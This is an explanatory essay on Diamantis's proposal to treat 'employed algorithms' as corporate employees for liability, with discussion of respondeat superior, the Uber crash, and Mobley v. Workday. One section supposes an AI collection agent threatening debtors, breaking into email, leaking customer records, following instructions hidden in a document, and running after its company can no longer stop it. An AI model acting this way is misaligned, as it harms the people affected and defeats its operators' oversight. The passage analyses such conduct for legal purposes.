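# Diamantis's labor model of corporate liability for AI

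## Employer liability and the gap that algorithms leave in it

The labor model of corporate liability would hold corporations liable for harm caused by some of their algorithms, in the same way that they are already liable for much of the harm their employees cause at work. Mihailis Diamantis, who teaches law and philosophy at the University of Iowa, proposed the model in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), an article in the *Duke Law Journal*. Under his proposal, a lender whose software discriminates would face the same suit, under the same rules, as a lender whose loan officer discriminates. The model covers only "employed algorithms," which are those over which the corporation has substantial control and from which it draws substantial benefits.

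### How a corporation comes to be liable

Most liability in American law, criminal or civil, requires an injurious act and a culpable mental state such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. These requirements are hard to apply to a corporation, which has no body to act with or brain to think with. The Supreme Court described a corporation in 1819 as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible." In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, an earlier article that lays much of the groundwork for the labor model, Diamantis (2021) describes two shortcuts lawmakers used to get around this difficulty.

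The law treats corporations as persons, so a statute that applies to "any person" covers them without the need for a separate code. The False Claims Act, for instance, makes liable any person, including a company, who knowingly presents a false claim to the federal government. But a court still needs a way to decide whether the company presented the claim and whether it knew the claim was false.

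To attribute acts and mental states to corporations, lawmakers borrowed a rule from the law of agency, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). Under this rule, an employer answers for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment. When the employer is a corporation, the law treats what those employees do, know and intend as the corporation's own acts, knowledge and intent. Diamantis points out that lawmakers could instead have looked for the corporate mind in a firm's decision procedures, ethos or data systems.

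The rule has two conditions, and neither is hard to meet. First, the employee must act within the scope of employment, which covers assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control. An employee who disobeys orders can still be acting within that scope. Second, the employee must intend to benefit the firm, though courts have accepted intent that was secondary to a selfish motive or that came to nothing. A firm is usually liable if a salesman lies to a customer to close a deal, but usually not if he steals the customer's wallet for himself.

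The employer's liability is strict, meaning it does not depend on the employer's own fault. A firm that trained and supervised the salesman well is still liable for the lie. The usual justification is that firms are best placed to train, monitor and discipline their staff, and would spend too little on doing so if others bore the cost of misconduct.

Only the employer's liability is strict, though. An employee must normally have committed a wrong, with whatever mental state the particular crime or tort (a civil wrong) requires, before the firm can be held liable for it. In the most adventurous extension of the rule, a federal appeals court in 1987 allowed prosecutors to add together what several bank employees each knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Few other courts have followed, and even that total included only what human beings knew.

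Many scholars consider respondeat superior far too broad because it punishes firms for misconduct by employees they could not have stopped. Diamantis accepts that the doctrine is broad, but argues in the 2021 article that it is too narrow in one respect.

### Harm without a wrongdoer

The liability gap Diamantis describes hardly arises with older software. Programmers wrote every line and specified every output, so a court could treat the program as a tool, like a car. A driver cannot escape a charge of reckless driving by saying that the car ran over the pedestrian.

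Machine learning weakens the comparison. Programmers give the system a goal and a set of training cases, and tell it in each case whether it reached the goal. The system adjusts itself after each case until it can do the task alone. The resulting code is often so complicated that no one can work out how it operates, and the system can behave in ways that no one foresaw. Diamantis stresses that this unpredictability is much of the point. Firms value employees who can apply an instruction sensibly to new circumstances, and value the same flexibility in software. But a system that finds solutions its makers did not anticipate will sometimes also cause harms they did not anticipate, and it can do so even if everyone who built and used it took proper care.

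In other cases someone did make a mistake, but the mistake does little to help a plaintiff. The programmers may work for an outside supplier rather than the firm that uses the system. They may have worked in a large team, where every line of code contributed to the harm but no single line was enough to cause it. Or the harm may come from an interaction between one company's program, another's use of it and a third's hardware.

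Diamantis explains in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019) that mental state requirements add a further obstacle. If employees were negligent or reckless in designing a system, respondeat superior can attribute that fault to the firm, which is enough where the law requires no more. But many of the most important rules for corporations do require more. Insider trading requires knowledge, price-fixing requires an agreement, and some forms of discrimination require a purpose to discriminate. A programmer who carelessly builds a trading system has not knowingly traded on inside information. *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a recent working paper on corporate liability, also notes that an AI system can cause harm even when no human or corporate actor had the required state of mind.

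An algorithm is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. An employee who injures someone is personally liable, though usually too poor to pay, and respondeat superior gives the victim a second, richer defendant in the employer. When an algorithm causes the injury without human fault, there is no liable employee, and because the firm's liability depends on a wrong by an employee, the victim may be unable to recover from the firm either. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) compares this problem with two familiar patterns. When a typhoon injures someone, the victim bears the loss and no one goes to prison, whereas a person who injures someone may have to pay or face punishment. An algorithm fits neither pattern because it is an artifact that people can train and switch off.

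In *Who Pays for AI Injury?*, Diamantis (2020) gives several reasons not to leave the loss with the victim. An injury caused by an algorithm is as bad as the same injury caused by a person. The gains from automation spread across society, while the injuries fall on particular groups. Firms that do not pay for a harm have too little reason to prevent it, and they may even prefer software to employees because it exposes them to less liability.

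### Poster sellers and a test car

Respondeat superior does work for some algorithmic harms, and the 2021 article includes a clear example involving several retailers that sold posters on Amazon Marketplace. Andrew Finch, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, described their scheme in *Remarks of Andrew C. Finch at the 44th Annual Conference* (2017). One seller programmed its software to find the lowest price any outside competitor was asking for a given poster and go just below it. Another programmed its software to match the first seller's price, so the two stopped undercutting each other. The scheme then largely ran by itself, apart from spot checks. Makan Delrahim, a later head of the division, told a House subcommittee that a former e-commerce executive had pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters sold online and received a six-month sentence.

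Prosecutors had no trouble applying the law in this case because people had agreed to fix prices and had written software to carry out the agreement. Those people had colluded, and respondeat superior attributed their collusion to their companies. Suppose instead that two retailers each install a pricing system that learns from experience, and both systems arrive at the same high prices without any human having planned it. Consumers lose just as much, but no employee has conspired with anyone. When Diamantis wrote in 2021, no antitrust case had yet alleged purely algorithmic collusion.

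Diamantis's main example of the gap is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian. A self-driving test car struck her as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car was a modified Volvo in which a unit of Uber had installed its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the NTSB says the system was controlling the car.

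On Diamantis's reading, no legally responsible human was driving, and the software could not be responsible because it was not a person. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Herzberg's family sued, but the company settled within two weeks of the crash, so no court ruled on whether it was liable. Diamantis argues that everyone had overlooked Uber as a third candidate for the driver, since it was a legal person and controlled the car.

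The crash illustrates the gap Diamantis describes, but imperfectly, because the NTSB did identify human failings. Diamantis mentions in a footnote that the operator seems to have been looking down, perhaps at her phone, and adds that human monitors of self-driving cars predictably lose attention. The NTSB gave the lapse much more weight. Its members voted unanimously, as Keith Laing reported in *The Detroit News*, that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. They also found that shortcomings at Uber had contributed.

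### Why not treat the algorithm as a product, or as a person?

In the 2021 article, Diamantis raises several objections to relying on products liability, which seems an obvious alternative. It makes manufacturers and sellers strictly liable for harm from defective products, so a victim need not find an employee who did anything wrong.

The law defines a product as something that a firm distributes commercially for use or consumption, so many of the algorithms that hurt people are not products. The software in a self-driving car that a consumer buys probably qualifies, but a lending model or trading program that a bank or hedge fund builds in-house and never sells does not.

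The victims are also often people whom strict products liability does not cover. Diamantis relies on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, which clearly provides for such liability only where a product physically harms its user or consumer, or that person's property. Some states, including Indiana, let injured bystanders sue, but he takes the general rule to be that they cannot. Herzberg was a pedestrian, and so a bystander. A rejected loan applicant is a would-be consumer of loans, not of lending software, and has suffered no physical harm. Diamantis also discusses Wanda Holbrook, whom an assembly robot crushed to death in 2015 at the car-parts plant where she worked. The robot's user was her employer rather than Holbrook herself, so when her husband sued five robotics companies for wrongful death, he had to look for an earlier negligent act that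 had indirectly led to it. One of the companies got out of the case in 2019, and the case against the others was still unresolved when Diamantis wrote.

Even where products liability applies, it leads only to damages. It has no criminal counterpart, and Diamantis thinks some corporate conduct calls for the public condemnation that only a conviction expresses. He would not want to create a criminal counterpart, however, because strict liability does not require blame, and most criminal lawyers believe punishment should. He also worries that strict liability for every algorithmic injury would slow useful innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage abroad.

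A more radical alternative is to make the algorithm itself a legal person that victims could sue. Diamantis had opposed this for years. His CV (2026) lists a 2017 paper on the subject, *Of, For, and By the People*, written with Joanna Bryson and Thomas Grant. The 2021 article cites that paper for the danger that giving algorithms rights would pose to the rights of humans, and adds more practical objections. Congress would have to rework the law on a huge scale, and it passes little legislation. It is doubtful that algorithms meet the conditions for personhood or ever will. A judgment against an algorithm would also achieve nothing, because it has no body to jail and no money to pay damages.

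Diamantis bases his warning about rights on the history of corporations. Legal responsibilities tend to bring rights with them, and the lawyers who first made corporations into legal persons could hardly have foreseen that the Supreme Court would protect corporations' political speech and religious beliefs, even when these compete with the interests of individuals. Unlike corporations, many algorithms can act without human beings once someone has designed them.

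Diamantis instead wants to treat the algorithm as part of a person the law already recognizes, the corporation. He compares it to a hand, which people use to do things but no one considers a separate agent. He addresses the argument mainly to judges, since they created most of the law of corporate liability and could extend it without waiting for legislation.

### From corporate minds to employed algorithms

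Diamantis worked toward the labor model in stages, addressing the two elements of liability separately. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis 2020) covers mental states. In it, he borrowed the "extended mind thesis" from philosophy, which holds that a mind includes whatever sufficiently assists its thinking, so a person's mind may include a rolodex or a calculator as well as a brain. He argued by analogy that courts should sometimes treat a corporation as knowing the information on its servers and as intending the decisions of its automated systems.

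This left open when an algorithm's act counts as the corporation's, a question Diamantis called logically prior in the 2021 article. He answered with the "beneficial-control account," under which the act is the corporation's if the corporation both controls the algorithm and benefits from it. At that point he did not regard algorithms as employees. He wrote that the specific conditions of respondeat superior could not apply to them directly, because an algorithm has no scope of employment and no mind to intend a benefit. He kept only the principles of control and benefit that he saw behind those conditions.

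The Duke article goes further by classifying some algorithms as employees for purposes of liability, so that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use the existing rules for employees. It draws on ways the law already defines employment by its function.

The paper's abstract opens with a forecast that algorithmic systems would replace 45 percent of human-held jobs by 2030, which Diamantis attributes to leading consultancies. Other estimates from the time were much lower. His 2021 article cites a prediction by the consultancy PwC that a first wave of automation would displace around 3 percent of jobs, rising to as much as 30 percent by the mid-2030s. The legal problem he describes does not depend on either number, but it matters more in practice as software does a larger share of corporate work.

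## When an algorithm counts as employed

The test for an employed algorithm has two parts, substantial control and substantial benefits. Both come from the 2021 beneficial-control account, where Diamantis explains at length what each involves and why neither is enough alone.

### Control

In the 2021 article, Diamantis ties control to prevention, so he looks for powers that would let a firm prevent injuries caused by an algorithm. The four he names are the powers to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions and shut it down. No single power is decisive, but the more of them a firm has, the more control it has. A firm can also hold a power indirectly, through legal or economic influence over another firm. For example, a retailer that cannot edit its supplier's pricing code, but provides half the supplier's revenue, could probably get the supplier to change it.

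Respondeat superior uses a much simpler measure of control, the scope of employment. Diamantis thinks this works for people because employment relationships vary little. An employer who can promote, dismiss and set pay can almost always train and discipline too. An algorithm's designer, its owner, its user, the owner of the hardware and the firm that monitors and updates it may be five separate companies. If the owner were always held liable, or always the designer, the liable firm would sometimes be one that had no power to prevent the harm. Diamantis accepts that several firms may have control at once, in which case each is a possible defendant.

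He also thinks that control alone would make corporations liable for too much. His example is a company that designed and runs a social media platform, modifies it regularly, and can override anything on it or take it down. The company has every power on the list, but users may still send offensive messages, infringe copyrights or steal identities, however responsibly it behaves. He thinks automatic liability would be unfair to the company, and that the law has no preventive interest in demanding more than responsible oversight. He also worries that such liability would hinder innovation, and he credits America's dominance in social media partly to the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users publish.

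### Benefit

The benefit test rests on fairness. When a court orders a corporation to pay, the money comes from shareholders, employees and creditors, most of whom did nothing wrong. Diamantis thinks this can be fair because the same people gain when the corporation does well, though he concedes in a footnote that the argument works better for shareholders than for the others. Similarly, he argues that if the corporation itself keeps what its workers produce, it should bear the harm they cause while producing it. Under a pure benefit test, injuries caused by an algorithm would count as the corporation's acts whenever the corporation claimed substantial productive benefits from the algorithm.

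This also goes too far, and Diamantis uses Google's search engine to show why. He cites estimates that Google earns between about $10 and $359 from an individual user, while some economists think the average user values internet search at $17,500. Users therefore get nearly all of the benefit. But it would make little sense to hold them liable instead of Google's owner when the search engine illegally uses someone's personal data.

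Diamantis gives no number for how large a "substantial" benefit must be, and he rejects a dollar threshold because firms would arrange their affairs to avoid it. The word must mean something closer to large in absolute terms than a large share of the total value. His search figures imply that Google captures at most about 2 percent of the value, so Google would not meet a test based on share even though it plainly controls the search engine. The benefit apparently need not be revenue. Diamantis sees no question that Uber claimed substantial benefits from the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, although it was a test vehicle. Uber presumably gained knowledge and the prospect of a future business.

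### Why Diamantis requires both

The control test and the benefit test each exclude a case that the other would wrongly include. A company that uses a search engine benefits from it but does not control it. The social media company controls its platform but, assuming it does not profit from the illegal use, does not benefit from it. Diamantis sees respondeat superior as a version of the same combination, with scope of employment and the employee's intent to benefit the firm as rough proxies for control and benefit, respectively.

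The platform example is less convincing under the Duke article's later definition. In 2021 Diamantis excused the company because it did not profit from the illegal use. The Duke article considers the benefits a corporation derives from the algorithm, and a social media company earns most of its money from the algorithms that run its platform. Those algorithms seem to count as employed, so the company would need another defense, perhaps that the wrong was the user's and not the algorithm's.

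The benefit test may also matter less than the control test. Diamantis observes that companies usually benefit from the algorithms they control, since they modify or drop those that don't benefit them. If that is right, few companies with control will avoid liability for lack of benefit, and most disputes will be about control.

Diamantis's discussion of Wanda Holbrook's death shows what such a dispute might involve. Her employer, Ventra Ionia, clearly benefited from the robot that killed her. But it does not seem to have designed the robot, and the public facts do not show whether it could have modified, overridden or shut down the robot. If it could not, Diamantis would not count the killing as Ventra Ionia's act. Holbrook's husband could then sue the robot's designer or maker, or another company that could monitor, update and stop it. In the unlikely case that no company had those powers,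 Diamantis would fall back on ordinary respondeat superior and look to the employee who authorized the use of a robot without such safeguards. He finds the Uber case much easier, because Uber seemed to have every kind of control.

### From corporate act to employee

In 2021, Diamantis meant the two tests to settle only whether a corporation had acted. A plaintiff would still have to show fault under another doctrine, and Diamantis considered respondeat superior a poor choice. He also thought an algorithm could not have a scope of employment. In the Duke article, he instead relies on the rules for employees, and he bases the change on "existing functional characterizations of employment."

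Courts have several functional tests of employment, which depend on how a working relationship operates, whatever the contract calls it. In a footnote to the 2021 article, Diamantis quotes a Virginia decision that lists four factors: who selects the worker, who pays, who can dismiss, and who has the power to control the work. The same footnote quotes Maine's highest court, which gave most weight to the right of either side to end the relationship without liability. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law on people who act for others, the test is whether the employer has a right to direct the "manner and means" of the work. Chang (2026) stresses in *Algorithm as Agent* that an employer who rarely uses that right still has it.

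Courts apply a broader test under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum wage and overtime law. In *Barfield v. N.Y. City Health & Hosps. Corp.* (2008), Anetha Barfield was a nursing assistant who worked at Bellevue Hospital through three referral agencies. The agencies employed her directly, and she did not work more than 40 hours a week for any one of them, according to the legal blog Second Circuit Civil Rights (2008). She sued the hospital for overtime and won because the Second Circuit held that the hospital was her joint employer. The court had asked the Labor Department about agency nurses in general, and the department's *Barfield Amicus Letter* (2007) treated joint employment as a question that depends on the facts of each case. The same court had held in *Zheng v. Liberty Apparel* (2003) that a company can be a joint employer even if it does not hire, fire or pay the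 workers or directly dictate their hours, according to a paper on the New York State Bar Association's website.

*Barfield* is a useful precedent for algorithms because it shows that a worker can have several employers at once. The power to shut down or override an algorithm is roughly like an employer's power to dismiss a worker or control the work, though wages have no obvious counterpart.

Congress defined employment broadly in the Fair Labor Standards Act to protect workers' pay, but a court deciding who must compensate an injured stranger normally uses the narrower common-law test. Chang quotes a federal appeals court that requires "much more significant and intrusive" control to make an agent an employee than to make someone an agent. All of these tests assume that the worker is human. Courts use them to separate employees from independent contractors, or to identify a second employer.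 The tests can help a court judge how closely a firm's relationship with its software resembles employment, but the step from resemblance to legal status comes from the labor model.

### Three firms behind one loan decision

Suppose a bank uses a vendor's system to screen loan applicants. The vendor built the system on a general-purpose model that a third company developed and supplies over the internet. The system rejects Black applicants more often than equally qualified white applicants, though nobody at any of the three companies intended this.

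| Firm | Powers | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Sets the cut-off score; can override a rejection or stop using the system; may be able to press the vendor for changes | Faster and cheaper lending decisions |
| Vendor | Designed the screening system; can modify it or switch it off for all customers | Fees from this bank and other lenders |
| Model developer | Designed the underlying model; can modify it or cut off the vendor's access | Usage fees, of which this system provides a tiny part |

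The vendor most clearly meets both tests. It designed the system, can correct it, and makes its living from it.

The bank is probably liable too. It benefits from the system much as it would from a loan officer, and it can reverse a rejection. Its power to stop using the system cannot count for much, since a company that uses a search engine can also stop, and Diamantis says such a company lacks control. The power to reverse a rejection matters more, because the bank can use it to prevent harm to a particular applicant. A large bank that sets the criteria and can demand changes has far more control than a small one that uses the system as supplied and lets rejections go out automatically.

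This gives banks a reason to sign away the power to override. In the 2021 article, Diamantis predicts that firms would divide up powers and profits to get around any fixed rule, which is one reason he prefers a flexible standard. A court could still find that the bank had kept effective control through its influence over the vendor.

Whether the model developer is liable depends on which algorithm the court considers. If it is the screening system, the developer probably lacks control, because it has no say in the lending criteria and cannot reverse a rejection. But if the bias came from the general model, which had learned to associate certain neighborhoods with default, the developer was the firm best able to fix the problem at its source, and it looks much more like an employer. Its benefits also depend on which algorithm is considered, since it earns little from the screening system but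 perhaps a great deal from the general model. The definition of an employed algorithm does not specify where one algorithm ends and another begins.

The developer would be in a stronger position if it had published the model for anyone to download, because it could no longer modify or withdraw the vendor's copy. Chang reaches a similar result under ordinary agency law for employers that run such models themselves. The employer has not delegated anything to the publisher, so the publisher is not its agent.

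Two or even three firms could therefore be liable for the same rejection. That helps the applicant, but courts would need a rule for dividing the damages. The firms might settle much of that division in their contracts, as Chang expects hiring-software vendors and employers to do.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal court in California is already considering a vendor's liability in a hiring case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

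Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint but let him try again. In July 2024 she rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the claims of disparate impact, which allege that the software disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone intended it to. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Lin found it plausible that customers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. She explained that a company that only sold a spreadsheet program would not become an agent if an employer used the program to filter out everyone over 40.

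The alleged agent is Workday the company, not the software it allegedly used to do the delegated work. This is easy to miss, partly because Chang, who defends the ruling, concludes that "the algorithm was always the agent," even though the essay's legal argument is about vendors. Lin came close to Diamantis's reasoning when she observed that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating a function to an automated agent and delegating it to a human, but the defendant in the case was a legal person. California's 2025 employment regulations similarly define an agent as a person who acts for an employer, including through an automated system.

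Under the labor model, a plaintiff would begin with the software and look for every firm that employed it. That could include the employers Mobley left out, since they can switch features on and off and override the results. Workday relies on those powers in its defense. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. That argument alone would not clear Workday under Diamantis's test, because more than one firm can have control.

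Chang would ask whether recruiters override the software in practice. If they almost never do, the vendor has in effect made the decision and is an agent. Diamantis's list consists of powers, so the employer's power to override the software would count toward its control even if unused. The two approaches are compatible, and both firms can be liable, but Chang's draws attention to the vendor and Diamantis's to the employer.

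No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that she treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy, even though its effects might vary among employers. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the amended claims, as Daniel Wiessner reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The next month, Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Workday had been denied an immediate appeal. On November 10 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and refuse class-action status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny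 lists the hearing for March 9, 2027.

### When an AI agent departs from its task

If an algorithm is an employee for purposes of liability, its corporation should also have an employer's defenses, including that the employee acted outside the scope of employment. Under the *Restatement*, employees leave that scope when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. It is unclear how this test would apply to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

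Suppose a company assigns an AI agent to collect overdue bills. If the agent threatens a debtor with arrest, it is doing its assigned work badly, and the company should be liable as it would be for a salesman's lie. This holds even if the company told the agent not to make threats, since employees can disobey instructions and still act within the scope of their employment. The company should probably also be liable if the agent breaks into a debtor's email to find out where the debtor banks, because the break-in serves the goal the company set. Liability is harder to decide if the agent abandons the bills and copies customer records to an outside website, because that does nothing for the company.

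A human employee who did this for private gain would be outside the scope of employment. But in 2021 Diamantis argued that algorithms have no minds and never intend to benefit anyone. If courts applied the intent rule literally, every real departure from assigned work would fall outside the scope, and companies would escape liability for some of the unforeseen behavior that worries him most. But the usual reason for the exception, that the employee was pursuing purely personal ends, would not apply to an algorithm, so a court that relied on that reason might hold the company liable for everything the algorithm did.

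Courts could replace intent with something they can observe, such as whether the conduct resulted from pursuing the goal the company had set. They could instead ask whether the company had the power to prevent the conduct. This second test is closer to Diamantis's reasoning about control, but it would cover nearly all conduct. A company that designed the agent, gave it access to the records and could have shut it down would be liable however strange the behavior was.

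The answer might differ if an outsider caused the departure, for instance by hiding instructions in a document the agent had to read. In Diamantis's similar example of the social media user, he would put some or all of the fault on the user and expect the company only to maintain responsible oversight.

An agent could also keep running after its company lost the power to stop it. The control test would not give a clear answer, because the company might still have designed the agent. Diamantis concedes that the beneficial-control account would help little with an algorithm that nobody controls or benefits from. In 2021 he assumed that a corporation was behind every significant algorithm, and thought that if that changed, the law might have to reconsider whether to make algorithms legal persons.

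## What the rule would lead firms to do

Diamantis wants the labor model to change what firms do before any harm occurs, as well as to compensate victims. He expects that firms would stop replacing employees with software just to escape liability, and that they would spend more on making the software safe.

### Automating to escape liability

In the 2021 article, Diamantis argues that if a firm pays for harm caused by its employees but not for the same harm caused by software, it has a strong incentive to automate even where automation would not otherwise be profitable or good for society.

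Diamantis's 2019 post focuses more on timing. Safe algorithms take years to program, train and test, and he thinks firms should introduce them through cautious pilots, patching problems as they emerge. A firm that automates to avoid liability has a reason to skip much of this. He calls automation itself "inevitable and desirable," and expects that treating employees and algorithms equally would remove only the incentive to rush.

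Diamantis goes further in the abstract of the Duke article, writing that some corporations have already discovered the loophole and are rapidly automating to limit their liability, though he names none of them there. The labor law scholar Cynthia Estlund provides indirect support in *After Work*, where she attributes automation partly to the costs and risks of employing people, some of which come from labor and employment law. She quotes an investment banker who says that chief executives now ask whether they can automate a job, then whether they can outsource it or give it to a contractor, and that "hiring an employee is the last resort." But the legal costs she has in mind include payroll taxes, which an employer owes whether or not its workers injure anyone. Her argument makes it plausible that liability for employees' wrongs also encourages automation, but it doesn't show how much. Diamantis's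 claims about automation and care are best read as predictions from economic reasoning.

### Paying for care

The 2021 article lists many ways a firm can make an algorithm safer. It can put a more diverse group of engineers on the project, choose the training data more carefully, test for longer before release and audit the results afterwards. It can also add software that checks whether the algorithm complies with rules while it runs, and fix problems through regular updates. Diamantis observes that firms would rather not spend money on these measures. A firm that has to pay for the harm, however, will buy a precaution whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents. Courts do not need to work out which precautions are worth having, because the firm has a strong incentive to do so itself.

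This reasoning assumes that the firm can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else can, which would make it what economists call the least-cost avoider. Diamantis uses the term for manufacturers when he explains products liability, and he similarly says that corporations in general have the most information about the harms they cause and the most power over the causes. The assumption is easy to accept when the alternative is the victim, since a loan applicant, for example, cannot test the lender's software.

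The economist and lawyer Alan Sykes analyzed the same question for human workers in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). Employer liability is most useful when the employer can influence how the employee works and the employee could not pay damages, because the threat of a lawsuit then does little to make the employee careful. An algorithm has no money and cannot be deterred by a lawsuit, so only the firm can respond to a financial incentive. The firm's influence over the algorithm depends on control, which Diamantis already requires.

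### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Diamantis. Suppose a firm can use either a worker or an algorithm for a job. The worker costs 100 and causes expected harm of 20 (the average, weighted by probability), which the firm pays for under respondeat superior. The algorithm costs 90 but causes expected harm of 50. An audit costing 15 would cut that harm to 10. Suppose also that under present law victims recover compensation for only a fifth of the harm the algorithm causes, perhaps because they can seldom find an employee who was at fault.

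| Option | Running cost, with any audit | Expected harm | Firm's total if it pays a fifth of algorithmic harm | Firm's total if it pays in full (also the social cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 100 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Algorithm, no audit | 90 | 50 | 100 | 140 |
| Algorithm, audit | 105 | 10 | 107 | 115 |

A firm that pays for a fifth of the harm will automate and skip the audit, since that costs it 100. The cost to society is 140, the highest of the three options. If the labor model applies, and all of the harm would count as a wrong had an employee caused it, the firm pays for all of it. Its cheapest choice is then the audited algorithm at 115, which is also the cheapest for society.

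Here the rule changes how the firm automates but not whether it does. If no audit were available, the rule would also affect whether the firm automates. The firm that pays a fifth would still choose the algorithm, while the firm that pays in full would keep the worker, because the worker's total cost would be 120 and the algorithm's 140. The firm that pays a fifth would even choose an algorithm that cost 105 to run, more than the worker's 100, because its total would be only 115. This is what Diamantis means by automation that would not otherwise be profitable.

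The firm can make the right decision about the audit even if it bears only part of the loss. The audit costs 15 and prevents 40 of harm, so the firm gains by buying it once it expects to pay for more than three-eighths of the harm. Bad publicity can provide some of this incentive. Diamantis mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist tweets. Embarrassment was presumably enough to make Microsoft shut it down.

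Shared liability can leave each firm below that threshold. Suppose the bank, the vendor and the model developer in the earlier loan example all count as employers, and a court divides the damages equally. A firm that paid for the audit alone would spend 15 and save only a third of 40, or about 13. The firms could agree to share the cost, and those that already have a contract often will. But Diamantis's control test identifies firms that had the power to prevent the harm, and a firm with that power may not be the one that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

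The example also treats the firm as a single person weighing costs. Diamantis concedes in the 2021 article that the shareholders, employees and creditors who ultimately pay a corporate penalty can usually do little to prevent another offense. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's budget may consider only the audit's cost of 15, particularly if any lawsuits would come after the manager has left. Liability improves the decision only if the firm makes the people who choose and run its software care about the eventual bill.

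### Firms that cannot pay

Now suppose the algorithm's harm comes as a rare disaster. Without the audit, there is a 1-in-100 chance of harm of 5,000, and the audit reduces the chance to 1 in 500. The expected harm is still 50 without the audit and 10 with it, and the firm is legally liable for all the harm. But the firm has assets of only 1,000, so it cannot lose more than that. It can expect to pay 10 without the audit and 2 with it, the same as when it was liable for a fifth of the harm, so it skips the audit again.

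Steven Shavell set out the general problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care and too much reason to take up dangerous activities. Making a firm liable under the labor model does not increase its assets. In this example, the audit is worth buying only for a firm with assets above 1,875.

A large company could create the problem on purpose by putting its riskiest algorithms in a subsidiary with few assets, since a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. But the 2021 article counts indirect control, so a parent that can order its subsidiary to change the algorithm, and that takes the profits, might also be an employer of the algorithm. A victim could then sue the parent directly, without first persuading a court to disregard the subsidiary's separate existence. Judges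 may hesitate, because most parents have this kind of influence and the exception could override much of the ordinary rule. The argument also would not help people harmed by a start-up with no rich parent.

Compulsory insurance would help more in that case. An insurer covering the full 5,000 would have to charge at least 50 without the audit and 10 with it, so the audited algorithm would again be the cheapest option. But the insurer would need to tell a real audit from a perfunctory one, and a firm might not find enough cover for the largest possible disasters.

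### Harm that nobody traces

Even a rich firm pays for only part of the harm if some victims never find out about it. A rejected loan applicant may not know that software made the decision, let alone that it treats other applicants better. The labor model spares the applicant from finding a guilty employee, but the applicant still has to notice the injury and connect it to the algorithm. If only one victim in five does both, the firm again pays for only a fifth of the harm. Courts could make up for this by multiplying the damages by five, but a firm with few assets could not pay the larger sum, and every firm would have more reason to hide what happened.

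Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman made this argument about human employees in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Monitoring deters wrongdoing, but it also uncovers wrongs for which the firm must then pay, so strict liability can lead a firm to monitor less. Suppose that in the example victims can prove two-fifths of the harm. The audit is then barely worth buying, because the firm's total cost is 109 with it and 110 without it. But if the audit report would let victims prove all of the remaining harm, the total cost with the audit rises to 115, and the firm is better off not buying it.

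Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likewise argues that liability may discourage the companies that build the most advanced AI models from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, although society relies heavily on these companies to discover those risks. Ramakrishnan considers liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse" if it stands alone, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks.

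A similar conflict affects how firms would design their systems. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis says that a good liability rule should promote explainability, meaning that people can find out why a program did what it did. But a firm that expects lawsuits may prefer a system that no plaintiff can explain to a jury.

Arlen and Kraakman would deal with the problem by reducing the penalty for firms that monitor their employees and report wrongdoing. The labor model could adopt this approach fairly easily in criminal cases, because federal sentencing guidelines already allow lower fines for companies with effective compliance programs, and the Duke article would apply existing rules about employees to algorithms. Ordinary damages are not reduced for monitoring, so an employer that watched its delivery driver closely owes as much for a collision as one that did not.

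### Too much care

Critics of respondeat superior worry instead that firms may spend more on compliance than the compliance is worth, because a firm can be liable even if a rogue employee deliberately got around a reasonable compliance program. Diamantis shares the criticism, but in 2021 he could reply that plaintiffs would still have to prove the firm's fault under some better test. One candidate is William Laufer's test of whether an average corporation of similar size and structure would have had the state of mind in question. This reply is harder to make for the Duke article, because the employer's own care is no defense under the rules for employees.

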